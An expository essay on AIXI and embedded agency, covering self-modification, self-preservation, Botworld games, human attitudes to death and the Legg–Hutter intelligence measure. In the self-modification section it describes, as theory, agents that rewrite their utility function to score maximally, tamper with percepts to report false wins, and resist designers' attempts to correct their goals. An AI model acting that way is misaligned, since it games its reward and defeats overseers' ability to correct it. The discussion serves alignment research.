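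An agent in this position also has no reason to risk its code for a small gain in reward. It already receives the highest possible reward, so nobody can offer it more, and any risk to its code could only lower its total.

The result depends on what happens after the code changes. Suppose the box kept its last setting when somebody deleted the agent's code. The reward would stay at 1, so a reward-seeking agent that foresaw this would have no reason to protect its code. The survival agent would still protect its code, which it values for its own sake.

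Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. The thresholds for using the box follow from their assumptions by simple algebra. The equivalence with the survival agent has a short proof in the special case, but only for an agent that already knows its environment. They think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would end up behaving similarly and that the result has a more general meaning, but they prove neither.

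The other agents are harder to classify. The goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place before it starts faking observations, or it might pursue its goal in the real world. The prediction-seeking agent also wants to keep its code, since the simpleton would expose it to unpredictable observations. But to use the box, it has to replace its view of the world with its own predictions, so it can't see danger. The knowledge-seeking agent protects its code because it needs to be intelligent to keep learning, but survival alone is not enough for it.

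Protecting its own code can also make an agent too cautious. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one cycle, then restores it, whenever the agent takes a certain action. The agent eventually gives up that action for good, so it never finds out whether the action later becomes harmless. AIXI would need a similar experience of loss and recovery to learn about its processor, but the lesson could also stop it from exploring.

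Ring and Orseau's agents still have an invulnerable computer. The environment stores their code, but an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs it. In this model, a hammer could damage the stored code but not the processor.

### Three ways to value a changed future self

An agent that knows it can change its own code also needs a way to judge the result. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model agents that can change either their policy or their utility function, which scores what happens. Under the paper's broad definition, a robot that patches its own software modifies itself. The hammer also counts as self-modification, as does a Mars rover driving into a rock and damaging its computer, because the damage changes the agent's later actions.

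"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" defines three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes its current policy will keep choosing its actions, however it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function but predicts the actions its modified self would take.

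Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, the agent can submit a command that changes its utility function so that every outcome scores 1. Suppose it now earns 0.5 per cycle, but after the change would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 by its original utility function. Suppose also that its discount factor is 0.9 and that the command doesn't affect the current cycle's reward.

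| Agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of submitting the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Ignorant | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Realistic | 5.0 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent submits the command because its future self will be perfectly satisfied. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it expects to keep playing as well as before. The realistic agent refuses because it foresees 0.5 now and only 0.1 per cycle afterwards, a total of 1.4.

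Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. For the hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that is always 1 is optimal (Theorem 14). The ignorant agent assigns an action the same value whatever self-modification comes with it (Theorem 15), so it may ruin itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also chooses actions that are optimal under its original utility function (Theorem 16). It therefore keeps its goals and the quality of its decisions, although its code may change in harmless ways.

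Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent performs well by its original standard, because its value function measures exactly that. They also prove that every optimal policy is safe, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy avoids self-modification, which is also true for ignorant agents. The theorem does not cover off-policy histories, so a later version of the agent may behave badly in situations that its own actions should never bring about.

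The third premise of the small-gain argument makes AIXI an ignorant agent in this sense. AIXI expects 5.01 from the hammer, so it presses the button. A realistic agent that knows the hammer will end its rewards expects 0.51 and doesn't press it. Everitt and colleagues let the agent choose its move and its modification separately, while in the hammer example they are a single action, but the calculation is the same.

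They also note that an agent could have a world model that includes self-modification and still use the ignorant value function. An accurate model of physics is therefore not enough to make an agent protect its hardware. The agent must also use that model to predict its own later choices.

Omohundro argued that agents will protect their goals as well as themselves, since a future self with different goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent will reliably do this only if it can anticipate the consequences of self-modification and judges them by its current utility function. The hedonistic agent anticipates the consequences but judges them by whatever utility function it will have later. The ignorant agent uses its current utility function but doesn't foresee that modifying itself will change how it acts.

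The realistic agent has drawbacks as well. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also turn off its own exploration, because exploring often lowers its expected utility. And it can still tamper with its percepts, for example by changing the chess software to report wins that never happened.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification will do, and leave open how it could learn this. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines agents that approve a self-modification only if they can prove that it meets their standard. Such an agent may reject obviously good changes if its reasoning about its successors is too weak, or approve obviously bad ones if that reasoning is so powerful that it becomes inconsistent.

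### A reward for rewriting one's own code

Botworld, a simulation from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows the opposite failure, in which AIXI doesn't give up its code even for a large reward. Its robots move around a grid, and each runs on a simple computer whose memory other robots can inspect.

In one small game, an AIXI robot starts in its home cell on the left, and a second robot in the right cell holds a valuable item. If a visitor stays for two turns, the second robot inspects the visitor's code. It carries the item to the left cell only if that code is the smallest program that never acts. To win, the AIXI robot has to move right and replace its own code with that program.

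According to the critics, an AIXItl that has learned the rules finds a program that moves right and then turns itself into the trivial program. AIXItl copies that program's outputs, so it moves right and then does nothing. But AIXItl's own code hasn't changed. It is only simulating the rewrite and producing the same inaction. The other robot inspects the code, finds it far more complicated than the trivial program, and stays where it is.

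A defender of AIXI objected that the robot wouldn't wait forever. When the other robot failed to move, AIXI would discard every program that had predicted doing nothing would work. This is a good objection to the story about endless waiting, but AIXI still wouldn't get the item, because it controls only its outputs, and in this game no output changes its code.

Nate Soares developed the case further in *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, a post on LessWrong. In his version, a robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1 and another called Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will swap only if Rob commits to the trade in advance. Omega can't simulate a program as large as AIXItl, so it checks whether the first eight slots of Rob's memory contain a short program that will plainly drop the cargo. Soares wrote a small program that wins the game, but AIXItl never wins, however large it is and however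 often it plays, because it can write to its output slot but not to the slots that hold its code.

AIXItl can fail even if nobody reads its code. In another of Soares's games, Rob and Omega each get 2 if they both cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but only after a long calculation. Omega watches Rob's temperature, and if Rob heats up, Omega refuses to cooperate and each gets 1. In Rob's place, AIXItl has to run a huge number of programs before every action, so it heats up even when it would have cooperated.

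Readers disagreed about what these games prove. One proposed a machine that runs AIXItl virtually and treats each output as a new program for the robot. The machine backs up AIXItl, runs the new program, and then restores the backup. This would let AIXItl rewrite the robot's code and win the trade. Soares had already considered connecting AIXItl's output to its code. He replied to such proposals that the resulting agent may stop following AIXItl's equation after the first cycle, so the proofs about AIXItl no longer apply to it. Restoring the backup avoids part of this problem, but the reader who proposed it admitted that AIXItl still wouldn't understand that it might die and would have no control over the backup.

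Another reader blamed the connection between AIXItl and the robot rather than AIXItl's intelligence, since people can't rewrite their brains at will or stop giving off heat either. Soares answered that human limitations don't excuse an agent that is supposed to be ideal. His games do show that AIXItl on a physical machine can do worse than another program of the same size and speed when other robots can respond to its code or its heat.

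The small-gain argument and the Botworld games both stem from AIXI's equation treating the running of its own code as fixed. With the hammer, AIXI ignores the possibility that its code will stop, and in Botworld it ignores the code's effect on other robots. However, the hammer is connected to one of AIXI's buttons, while the Botworld robot has no button that alters its code. If it had one, AIXI would press it as soon as its programs predicted that the other robot would then bring the item home. Its indifference to its code would help it here, even if it wrongly expected to keep choosing actions afterwards.

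### A successor in the robot

In the comments on his post, Soares applied the same point to self-protection, arguing that AIXItl "wouldn't pay a penny" to stop a cosmic ray from damaging the code that makes its predictions.

One reader argued that AIXI could learn that it was a physical robot, but then found the same obstacle as with program E. AIXI supplies the robot's outputs from outside the simulation.

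Another reader pointed out that AIXI's mixture also includes worlds in which its actions stop having any effect after a certain moment and another program, a "successor", controls the robot. Suppose the successor would earn 0.1 per cycle and switching to it pays an immediate 0.51. A program that correctly describes this predicts a total of 0.51 + 0.9 = 1.41, as a realistic agent would. AIXI could therefore make the right decision with its equation unchanged, if such programs had enough weight.

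Alex Mennen, a participant in the discussion, doubted that they would. AIXI needs the right prediction before it changes its code, but the evidence for the prediction arrives only afterwards, when another program is in control.

### Choosing the program before it runs

Another approach is to define an agent that the environment itself computes. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, give such a definition.

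They first put both the agent's code and its memory in the environment, while an outside device still runs the code. Then they remove the outside device. The environment becomes like a Turing machine with one tape set aside for the agent, except that the same machine reads and writes all the tapes. Let π₁ be the program that the designers initially write on the agent's tape, and let π_*t* be the contents of that tape at time *t*. The best initial program is

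$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1:\ \ell(\pi_1)\le l} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

where π_{<*t*} stands for the contents at all earlier times, π_{1:*t*} for the contents up to and including time *t*, ρ predicts how the tape will change, γ_*t* is the weight of each moment, and *u* assigns a utility to the contents so far. The initial program can have at most *l* bits, because the best program might otherwise be infinitely long.

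This equation takes a single maximum, at the start, whereas AIXI's takes a new one in every cycle. Whoever writes π₁ makes the only real choice, because physics then determines everything, including the agent's decisions.

Suppose the designers compare a program that always presses L with one that presses the hammer button. If ρ correctly predicts that the hammer will destroy the computer, and the utility matches the usual rewards, the first program is worth 5.0 and the second 0.51. The designers choose the first, even though it is a fixed rule that contains no beliefs about hammers. Under this definition, the foresight is in ρ, so the designers need a good enough ρ before they switch the machine on.

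This definition also accounts for the effects of the agent's own computation. A slow program loses time in the real environment, and overheating affects how well a program does, as in Soares's second game. By contrast, a designer of AIXItl has to set its time limit by hand. Unlike AIXI, the best program of at most *l* bits could run on an actual computer, but no computer could find that program by an exact calculation if ρ were a universal mixture.

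In return, Orseau and Ring give up on an agent that eventually does as well as every other agent in every environment. An environment that contains an agent's code can treat that agent differently from all others. For any reward-seeking agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

Under this definition, the agent also has no clear boundary. Orseau and Ring imagine an agent made of cells in a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to simple rules. The agent contains a pattern called a "heart", which moving patterns from outside can destroy. Its utility is 1 as long as the heart exists, so the best initial program has to find ways to avoid those moving patterns. But the agent may drift away from its original cells or mix with its surroundings. The designers then have to decide, through the utility function,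 which part of the world should survive.

The environment can change an agent's memory as well as its code. In a companion paper, Orseau and Ring show that in some environments that can change memory, the best behaviour has to be truly random.

### Predicting one's own actions

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares separates an embedded agent's task into two problems. The agent has to infer what kind of universe contains and computes it, and it has to achieve its goals there. Orseau and Ring's definition leaves the inference to ρ. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead describes agents that keep learning after they start. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe and predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

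Such an agent's predictions converge to the truth if its hypotheses include the true universe, a condition known as a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent. Adding the agent's policy to its hypotheses changes its predictions, which may change its best policy. The new policy may then be missing from the hypotheses, and adding it may change the best policy again.

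To break this circle, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* introduces the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can reason about universes in which agents use that same predictor, and proves that it exists. Agents that use it can therefore include themselves among their hypotheses, which AIXI cannot do. But the convergence proof covers only the history that actually occurs, so it doesn't guarantee correct predictions about a hammer that the agent never uses.

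These agents also treat their own choices as evidence. Suppose two copies of an agent must each decide whether to cooperate, and each would gain by betraying the other, whatever the other does. An agent that considers only the effects of its choice will betray its copy. An embedded agent expects its copy to make the same choice, and it cooperates because mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual betrayal.

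Treating choices as evidence could also change the decision about the hammer. In the earlier example, program N, in which the robot's processor chooses its own actions, had 99% of the weight but no influence on AIXI. An agent that treats its choices as evidence can instead ask what N predicts if the processor presses R. Suppose that N then predicts 0.51 followed by nothing, and that a version of E that also predicts actions has the remaining 1% of the weight. If N and E consider R equally likely, pressing it is worth

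$$0.99 \times 0.51 + 0.01 \times 5.01 \approx 0.56$$

The agent keeps its hardware, which is worth 5.0.

The same reasoning fails if N predicts the agent's action with too much confidence. Suppose N gives probability 1 to the processor pressing L. When the agent considers R, it has to set N aside, because R contradicts N. Only E is left, and under E, R is worth 5.01, so the agent smashes its hardware for an extra 0.01. This can happen even if N gives R a small positive probability. If E gives R a probability of one half, the agent presses R whenever N gives R a probability below about 1 in 89,000.

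## How does this differ from the way humans value their bodies?

The agent in the last calculation smashes its processor because one of its programs is too confident about what the agent will do. People seldom need such accurate predictions of their own behaviour to stay safe. Pain and fear make them avoid danger before they have reasoned about it. As children they learn that they are bodies, and that bodies like theirs die. Many also value being alive for its own sake. AIXI begins with none of these protections. A designer could give it something like pain, and experience could teach it part of what children learn about death, but nothing it learns can change what its equation maximises.

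### Pain and fear

When someone touches a hot stove, a spinal reflex pulls the hand back before the person feels pain. The pain that follows teaches them to avoid hot stoves. Neither the reflex nor the pain requires them to know what would happen if the stove destroyed their body.

AIXI has no counterpart to human reflexes, because all its actions come from the same calculation of expected reward. Engineers could add a circuit that overrides dangerous movements, but AIXI would treat the circuit as part of its environment and might work around it. AIXI can learn from something like pain if sensors lower its reward when they detect damage.

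Neither people nor AIXI can learn from their own deaths. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes death as a slow but accurate signal that shapes faster, more fallible kinds of learning, with pain as an example. People inherit pain from ancestors who survived long enough to have children, so their aversion to injury was partly shaped by the deaths of others. AIXI's universal prior, by contrast, favours short programs regardless of what happened to earlier robots that relied on them. A company that built many AIXI robots and copied the reward wiring of those that lasted would be applying a similar kind of selection.

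Some people are born unable to feel pain. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes a boy who performed street theatre by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died at about fourteen after jumping off the roof of a house. The researchers then examined six children aged 4 to 14, from three families, who had never felt pain. All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting them in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had suffered fractures or bone infections, which doctors discovered late because the only signs were that the children limped or stopped using a limb.

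These children could feel touch and pressure, and their parents, teachers and doctors considered their intelligence normal. Lack of pain therefore explains their injuries better than lack of understanding does, although the biting happened at an age when no child understands much about injury.

Figures from larger groups are harder to interpret. *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* covers 181 patients with a form of the condition that also prevents sweating. It reports self-mutilation in 75%, fractures or joint deformities in 64%, and recurrent infections in 24%. For the same form, Axelrod and Gold-von Simson (2007), in *Hereditary sensory and autonomic neuropathies*, report self-mutilation in 88% and fractures in 71%. According to *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis*,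 earlier observations put mortality before age three at close to 20%, though survival has since improved. But people who can't sweat can die of fever, and 75% of the 181 patients had an intellectual disability, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of not feeling pain.

There is little evidence about the lifespan of people who lack only pain. Cox and colleagues found no reported increase in early deaths in their three families, but data on six children can't show much about adult survival. GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* notes that few males with the condition are older than 20, and connects this with risk-taking, such as picking fights and doing extreme sports.

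Knowledge can partly replace pain. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who began biting her fingers at six months. By age five she had stopped, because adults had taught and reasoned with her. Knowledge gave less protection to the 42-year-old man in *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy*. He had known since childhood that he felt no pain, but he often burned his fingers with lit cigarettes, and unnoticed fractures had deformed his joints.

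Unlike the smoker, who needed a reminder when the cigarette burned down, AIXI would need none if a sensor reported the heat, because it takes every percept and every possible action fully into account. A pain signal would matter to AIXI mainly before it had learned the consequences of damage.

Fear can keep people away from a danger that has never hurt them. In 1960, the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk placed babies on a board between a shallow drop and a deep one, both covered with strong glass. Of the 27 babies who left the board, all crawled over the shallow side at least once and only three crawled over the deep side. Later experiments suggest that this caution grows with crawling experience, so it may not be innate, but babies can develop it without having fallen off a cliff. AIXI avoids jumping off a cliff for the first time only if its programs predict low rewards, or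 no percepts, after the jump.

Fear also affects how people respond to dangers they know about. In 2011, Justin Feinstein and colleagues described S.M., a woman who had lost her amygdala, a brain region central to fear, to disease. She said that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them. But in a pet shop she handled one with great curiosity and repeatedly asked to touch larger ones, although the staff had warned her that they could bite.

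### How children learn that they will die

Most children have heard the word "death" by the age of three, according to *Research on the development of the concept of death in children*. *Developmental Understanding of Death and Grief Among Children During COVID-19 Pandemic*, which draws on work by Mark Speece and Sandor Brent, reports that a typical four-year-old still thinks that the dead can come back to life and that death happens to old people and sometimes to evil people. Children don't see death as unavoidable until they are about eight to ten.

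Psychologists divide the mature concept of death into parts because children may grasp one part before another. *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death* lists seven parts. The table compares each with the closest equivalent that programs in AIXI's mixture can represent.

| Part of the human concept | Nearest equivalent in AIXI's programs |
|---|---|
| All functions of body and mind stop | Percepts stop, or stay dark with a reward of 0 |
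| The dead do not come back | The percepts never recover |
| All living things die, and only living things | All machines of a certain kind can fail |
| Death will happen to oneself | AIXI's own percept line fails as other lines have |
| Death is inevitable | Every line fails sooner or later |
| Death comes from a breakdown of the body | A crushed processor leaves AIXI's actions without effect |
| Nobody knows in advance exactly when | Failure involves chance |

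AIXI could learn most of this by watching other machines, but only as changes in its percepts and in the effects of its actions.

In the discussion under *The Problem with AIXI*, one reader wrote that he couldn't grasp what it is like not to exist, but knew that he would neither learn nor act after dying, and thought an AI needed nothing more. Rob Bensinger replied that AIXI's hypotheses concern only its own inputs and their causes, so AIXI cannot directly represent a world that has gone on without it. The reader disagreed, arguing that a program can simulate an entire universe, including times and places where no agent exists. The reader's standard seems sufficient for the choice about the hammer. An AIXI that expects its actions to have no effect and its rewards to be 0 after the blow will keep its hardware, even if it cannot picture its own absence.

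The same reader, a parent, said that mistakes like AIXI's would have maimed or killed his children long ago if nobody had watched over them. Bensinger agreed that children make such mistakes, but thought the important question was whether AIXI "ever grows up into a consistently rational agent".

People grow up without ever experiencing death, so they have the same gap in their evidence as AIXI. In principle, each birthday is slight evidence for the theory "everyone dies except me". The evidence stays weak because ordinary life is fairly safe. About one person in five in the United States lives to 90, so reaching that age makes this theory only five times more likely relative to the theory that everyone dies. Someone who began by thinking it a thousand times less likely would still think it two hundred times less likely at 90.

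In the lamp box, by contrast, the risk was 10% in every cycle, and 50 survivals moved the odds by a factor of 194. A robot whose risks were as low as a person's would lose little of its caution by surviving. Its initial scepticism about the exception matters more. People have reasons for scepticism beyond counting survivors. They know how hearts and brains fail, and they have the same organs as those who have died.

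### What people charge for a small risk of death

Humans trade some physical safety for other things they value. They drive to a slightly better restaurant and take dangerous jobs for higher pay. Governments use such choices to estimate the value of a statistical life, which is the amount that a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. The US Department of Transportation set it at $13.2 million for 2023. At that value, a million people would each pay $13.20 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would prevent one death on average.

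AIμ also trades risk against reward. In the original hammer example, it stands to lose rewards worth 4.5, so it will accept a one-in-a-million risk of losing them for any gain above 0.0000045. For a gain of 0.01, it will accept a risk of up to 1 in 450, hence the 0.998 threshold. The official American rate values a 1-in-450 risk of death at about $29,000. That is roughly twice the risk American loggers accept in a year.

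Humans, like AIXI, will risk their bodies for a modest gain. AIXI's error in the anvil problem is misjudging the size of the risk. A person would make the same mistake if they accepted $29,000 to pull a lever that was certain to kill them, believing the risk of death was below 1 in 450.

The comparison fails for large risks. The official value of $13.2 million comes from small risks, and few people would accept certain death for that amount. Money is of little use to someone who will die before spending it, and each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. AIμ counts a reward in full even if its hardware fails immediately afterwards, so the gain it requires rises in proportion to the risk. It would accept certain destruction for any immediate gain above 4.5. No such gain is possible in the example, because a reward cannot exceed 1. The largest possible gain is 0.5, and AIμ would accept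 a risk of destruction of up to one in nine to get it.

### Dying for others, and for heaven

A parent may run into a burning house to save a child, knowing the attempt will probably be fatal. The parent wants the child to live, including in the years the parent won't see. People who write wills or buy life insurance also care about what happens after they die.

Suppose a rescue robot has two people in its care and receives a reward of 0.5 per cycle for each one who is alive. A fire is about to kill one of them, and the robot can save that person only by destroying its own computer at the end of the current cycle. The usual discount factor of 0.9 applies.

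| Agent | Let one person die | Save both and lose the computer |
|---|---|---|
| AIμ, which knows that its rewards will end | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| AIXI, if it is certain that its rewards will continue | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| An agent that values the two lives themselves | 5.0 | 10.0 |

AIμ saves itself because it gains nothing from a life that continues after its last reward. AIXI acts like the hero, but only because it expects to survive and collect the reward. A third agent has a utility that depends on the state of the world instead of a signal from a sensory channel, as one commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* recommended. This agent makes the sacrifice knowing that it will be destroyed.

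Another commenter claimed that humans grasp death no more deeply than AIXI does. Bensinger answered that if that were true, human adults would routinely drop real anvils on their heads. A third commenter replied that AIXI wouldn't necessarily do so either, since it only believes that its percepts can never stop. The commenter thought this was much like the belief in an afterlife that most humans hold. *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death* notes that under some religious conceptions, death ends the functions of the body but not those of the mind.

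Pain and fear deter believers from killing themselves to reach heaven, but some religions have also needed rules against it. In *The City of God*, Augustine considered the argument that Christians should kill themselves immediately after baptism, while free of sin, and rejected it because suicide is itself a sin. A rule against suicide changes the reward for that route to heaven but may leave others open. In eighteenth-century Denmark, some people who wanted to die murdered a child so that they would be executed, expecting to repent first and be saved. A 1767 law abolished the death penalty for these murders to remove the incentive.

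Given their beliefs, these killers reasoned much as AIXI would if it expected maximal reward after losing its hardware. But they sought an enormous gain, whereas the small-gain argument concerns an extra 0.01. They also expected to leave this world. In the simulation of the room that ignores the processor, AIXI expects to stay in the same laboratory and press the same buttons without a computer. This is closer to believing that one will become a ghost than to believing in heaven, and few people who believe in ghosts plan to continue their work after death.

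### What death takes away

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because everything good or bad consists in sensation and death ends sensation. He also argued that death harms no one, since it is not present while we exist and we no longer exist once it is.

Thomas Nagel replied in his 1970 essay *Death* that death can be bad because of what it takes away, even if being dead is not unpleasant. He imagines an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. The patient doesn't mind, yet we think something terrible has happened to this person, because we compare the new condition with the life the injury prevented.

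AIμ compares futures in the same way. Under the recursive definition of value, death is worth 0, which fits Epicurus's claim that death contains nothing bad. AIμ still avoids death because continuing is worth 5.0. This fits Nagel's deprivation view, in which death is bad because of the goods it takes away, except that reward is the only good AIμ can lose.

An agent closer to Epicurus would care about the quality of its remaining life, not its length. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus says a wise person chooses the most pleasant life over the longest, just as they choose the most pleasant food over the largest amount. Suppose an agent maximises its average reward over the cycles it has left to live. If carrying on gives an average of 0.5, and smashing its hardware gives one cycle at 0.51 followed by death, the agent will smash its hardware even though it knows it will die. Epicurus did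 not draw this conclusion, and in the same letter he mocks the idea that people should die as soon as they can. AIXI maximises its total reward, so if it accepts the 0.51 and then dies, it must have made a false prediction.

AIμ and Nagel also differ on the brain injury that reduces an adult to the mental state of a contented infant. If the injury raised the reward from 0.5 to 0.6 in every later cycle, AIμ would choose it, because it would give no weight to anything else it lost. Nagel thinks people lose more than pleasant experiences. He also holds that experience itself has positive value, so life can be worth living even when its bad elements outweigh the good ones.

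In "Death", Thomas Nagel argues that the value of life does not attach to the body's survival alone. He suggests that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now, then dying twenty years later without waking up. If he is right, people who value life for its own sake mostly value conscious life, and value their organs as a means to it. Attachment to one's own body is harder to test, since pain, fear and habit would produce much of the same behaviour. AIXI values neither conscious life nor its own body for its own sake, even if a designer rewards it for keeping its body intact.

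On the deprivation view, death is bad only if the life it prevents would have been good. Whether AIμ's rewards are positive or negative doesn't show whether its life feels good. AIμ tries to stay alive when its rewards range from 0 to 1 and seeks death when they range from −1 to 0. But in a world that can never end, both versions make exactly the same choices, so their behaviour gives no evidence that one enjoys itself and the other suffers. A person who longs to die usually has painful feelings that explain the wish, whereas the position of zero on the reward scale completely explains why AIμ seeks death.

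### Whether it has to be the same body

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) begins its discussion of personal identity with a machine that scans a traveller's body on Earth, destroys it, and builds an exact replica on Mars from new matter. The replica remembers the traveller's life and carries out the traveller's plans. Parfit argues that this is about as good as ordinary survival, because the traveller's memories, intentions and character continue, and it matters little whether they do so in the same body.

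Other philosophers disagree. Bernard Williams asked readers to imagine that somebody will torture them tomorrow, after replacing their memories with another person's. Most would still be afraid, which suggests they expect to go wherever their body goes. Philosophers who believe a person is essentially a living animal conclude that Parfit's scanner kills the traveller.

Parfit's case is easier to imagine with a computer. Suppose a second machine holds a full copy of AIμ's program and history, and takes over as soon as the hammer crushes the first. The usual rewards continue, so smashing the first machine is worth 0.51 + 4.5 = 5.01, and AIμ does it. This is not a mistake, and a follower of Parfit could approve. AIμ is indifferent to which machine it runs on, and some thoughtful people take the same position about their own bodies.

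Parfit also considers a scanner that leaves the traveller alive on Earth, with a few days to live, while the replica starts work on Mars. He thinks the traveller should regard this prospect as nearly as good as surviving. AIXI's equation doesn't cover this case, because it refers to a single history, and after the scan there would be two.

Parfit's traveller would want to be sure the machine on Mars works before pressing the button. An AIXI that expects its percepts to continue no matter what happens to its processor would press the button even if there were no machine on Mars.

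## Does indifference to its hardware disqualify AIXI as a model of intelligence?

A traveller who presses the button when there is no machine on Mars makes a fatal mistake, and critics of AIXI conclude that an agent prone to such mistakes cannot be a model of intelligence. Whether they are right depends on how intelligence is defined. Under the best-known formal definition, AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible, whatever it does to its hardware, so critics have to show that this definition is flawed.

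### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for the common core of experts' informal definitions and settled on this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into a formula. The intelligence of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The sum runs over computable environments μ, *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, and *V* is π's expected total reward in μ. The rewards in each environment define its goal. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward is at most 1, so they don't have to choose a horizon or a discount.

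IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is a single environment with a small weight. A simple program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit some pattern in most environments. But it can't solve the lamp box, which rewards switching between two buttons, because it doesn't keep track of which button it pressed last. Longer memory and planning both raise the score. Legg and Hutter imagine a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, while climbing gives none until the agent slides down. An agent that considers only the next reward won't climb.

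AIXI gets the highest score because the weighted sum of a policy's rewards across all environments is its expected reward in the mixture, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises this. In the two-button box with two cycles, where programs A and B had weights of 0.8 and 0.2, always pressing L scores 2, and trying R first scores 2.4. Someone who knew in advance which program was running could average 3.2, by earning 2 under A and 8 under B. No single policy can do that, because A and B look the same until the first press of R.

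Legg and Hutter say they derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI is the most intelligent agent by this measure, so anyone who accepts the measure can't cite AIXI's behaviour as evidence against its intelligence, even if AIXI smashes its own processor.

### Where damage appears in the score

An agent in this formula is only a function from histories to actions. Legg and Hutter allow it to be a machine, an incomputable function or a person pressing keys, and its internal workings don't affect its score. A huge table of precomputed answers would therefore score the same as a clever program with the same outputs.

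The score does include the reward a policy loses when the environment stops responding. If an environment gives no reward after R, whatever the agent does next, a policy that presses R loses all the reward it would have earned later. In the 2007 version, percepts never stop, so death can be represented only as an endless series of zero rewards. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a version that also includes environments that end. Both kinds of death have the same value, by the theorem of Martin and colleagues.

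But the formula has no term for damage to the policy. It calculates every reward as if π chose every action, so damage to the machine that computes π counts only if the environment represents its effects. For example, in program E, the robot continues to carry out the agent's choices after the hammer crushes its processor. In program F, the crushed processor stops the robot, and the rewards end.

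| Policy | Total reward under E | Total reward under F |
|---|---|---|
| Always press L | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Press R once, then L | 5.01 | 0.51 |

Legg and Hutter's limit of 1 would require dividing all these rewards by 10, which doesn't affect the comparison. If the two policies earn the same in every other environment, pressing R gets the higher score when E has more than 449 times the weight of F. AIXI presses R under the same condition, since F then has less than 1/450 of their combined weight. So the measure can't be used to detect AIXI's mistake, because a prior that makes AIXI smash its processor also gives a higher score to smashing it.

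E could correctly describe a robot that receives its decisions by radio from a computer in another building, while F describes a robot with its computer on board. The two robots can have the same policy, and therefore the same score, even though the hammer ruins only one of them. Legg and Hutter argue that an agent with a high score must work well in a wide range of environments. This is true of a policy, but a machine with that policy is only guaranteed to work well while it keeps computing it.

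### An ideal for physical reasoners

Yudkowsky and Bensinger consider AIXI the wrong ideal, because every real reasoner is a physical object. Engineers should be able to improve a design by bringing it closer to the ideal. Perfect chess play is a useful ideal in this sense, since a program that searches deeper usually plays better. But a better approximation of AIXI may do worse in the physical world. If the prior favours E strongly enough, a crude approximation might miss the extra 0.01 and leave the hammer alone, while an accurate one finds the extra 0.01 and destroys its processor. In Soares's trading game, a small program wins, but AIXItl never does, no matter how large it is.

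These critics need a measure of intelligence that scores machines instead of policies. Orseau and Ring's definition provides one, because it scores the program that the designers write into the world, and physics determines what happens after that.

Defenders of AIXI can reply that such a score measures toughness as well as intelligence. If the same program runs in a robot with a steel case and in one with a cardboard case, the steel robot will probably earn more reward, but it is no more intelligent.

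Critics can avoid this confusion by comparing different programs in identical robots. If one earns 5.0 and the other earns 0.51 because it pressed R, the difference comes from their decisions, so the reply doesn't defend AIXI in the hammer example. But if we score machines, an environment that can inspect an agent's code can reward two programs differently even when they make the same choices. A program's score then depends partly on how common such environments are, which has little to do with how well it reasons.

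### What a theory may leave out

Defenders of AIXI often accept that it ignores its own hardware, but see this as a normal simplification. Physicists similarly model gases as if their molecules took up no space, and computer scientists study Turing machines with unlimited tape.

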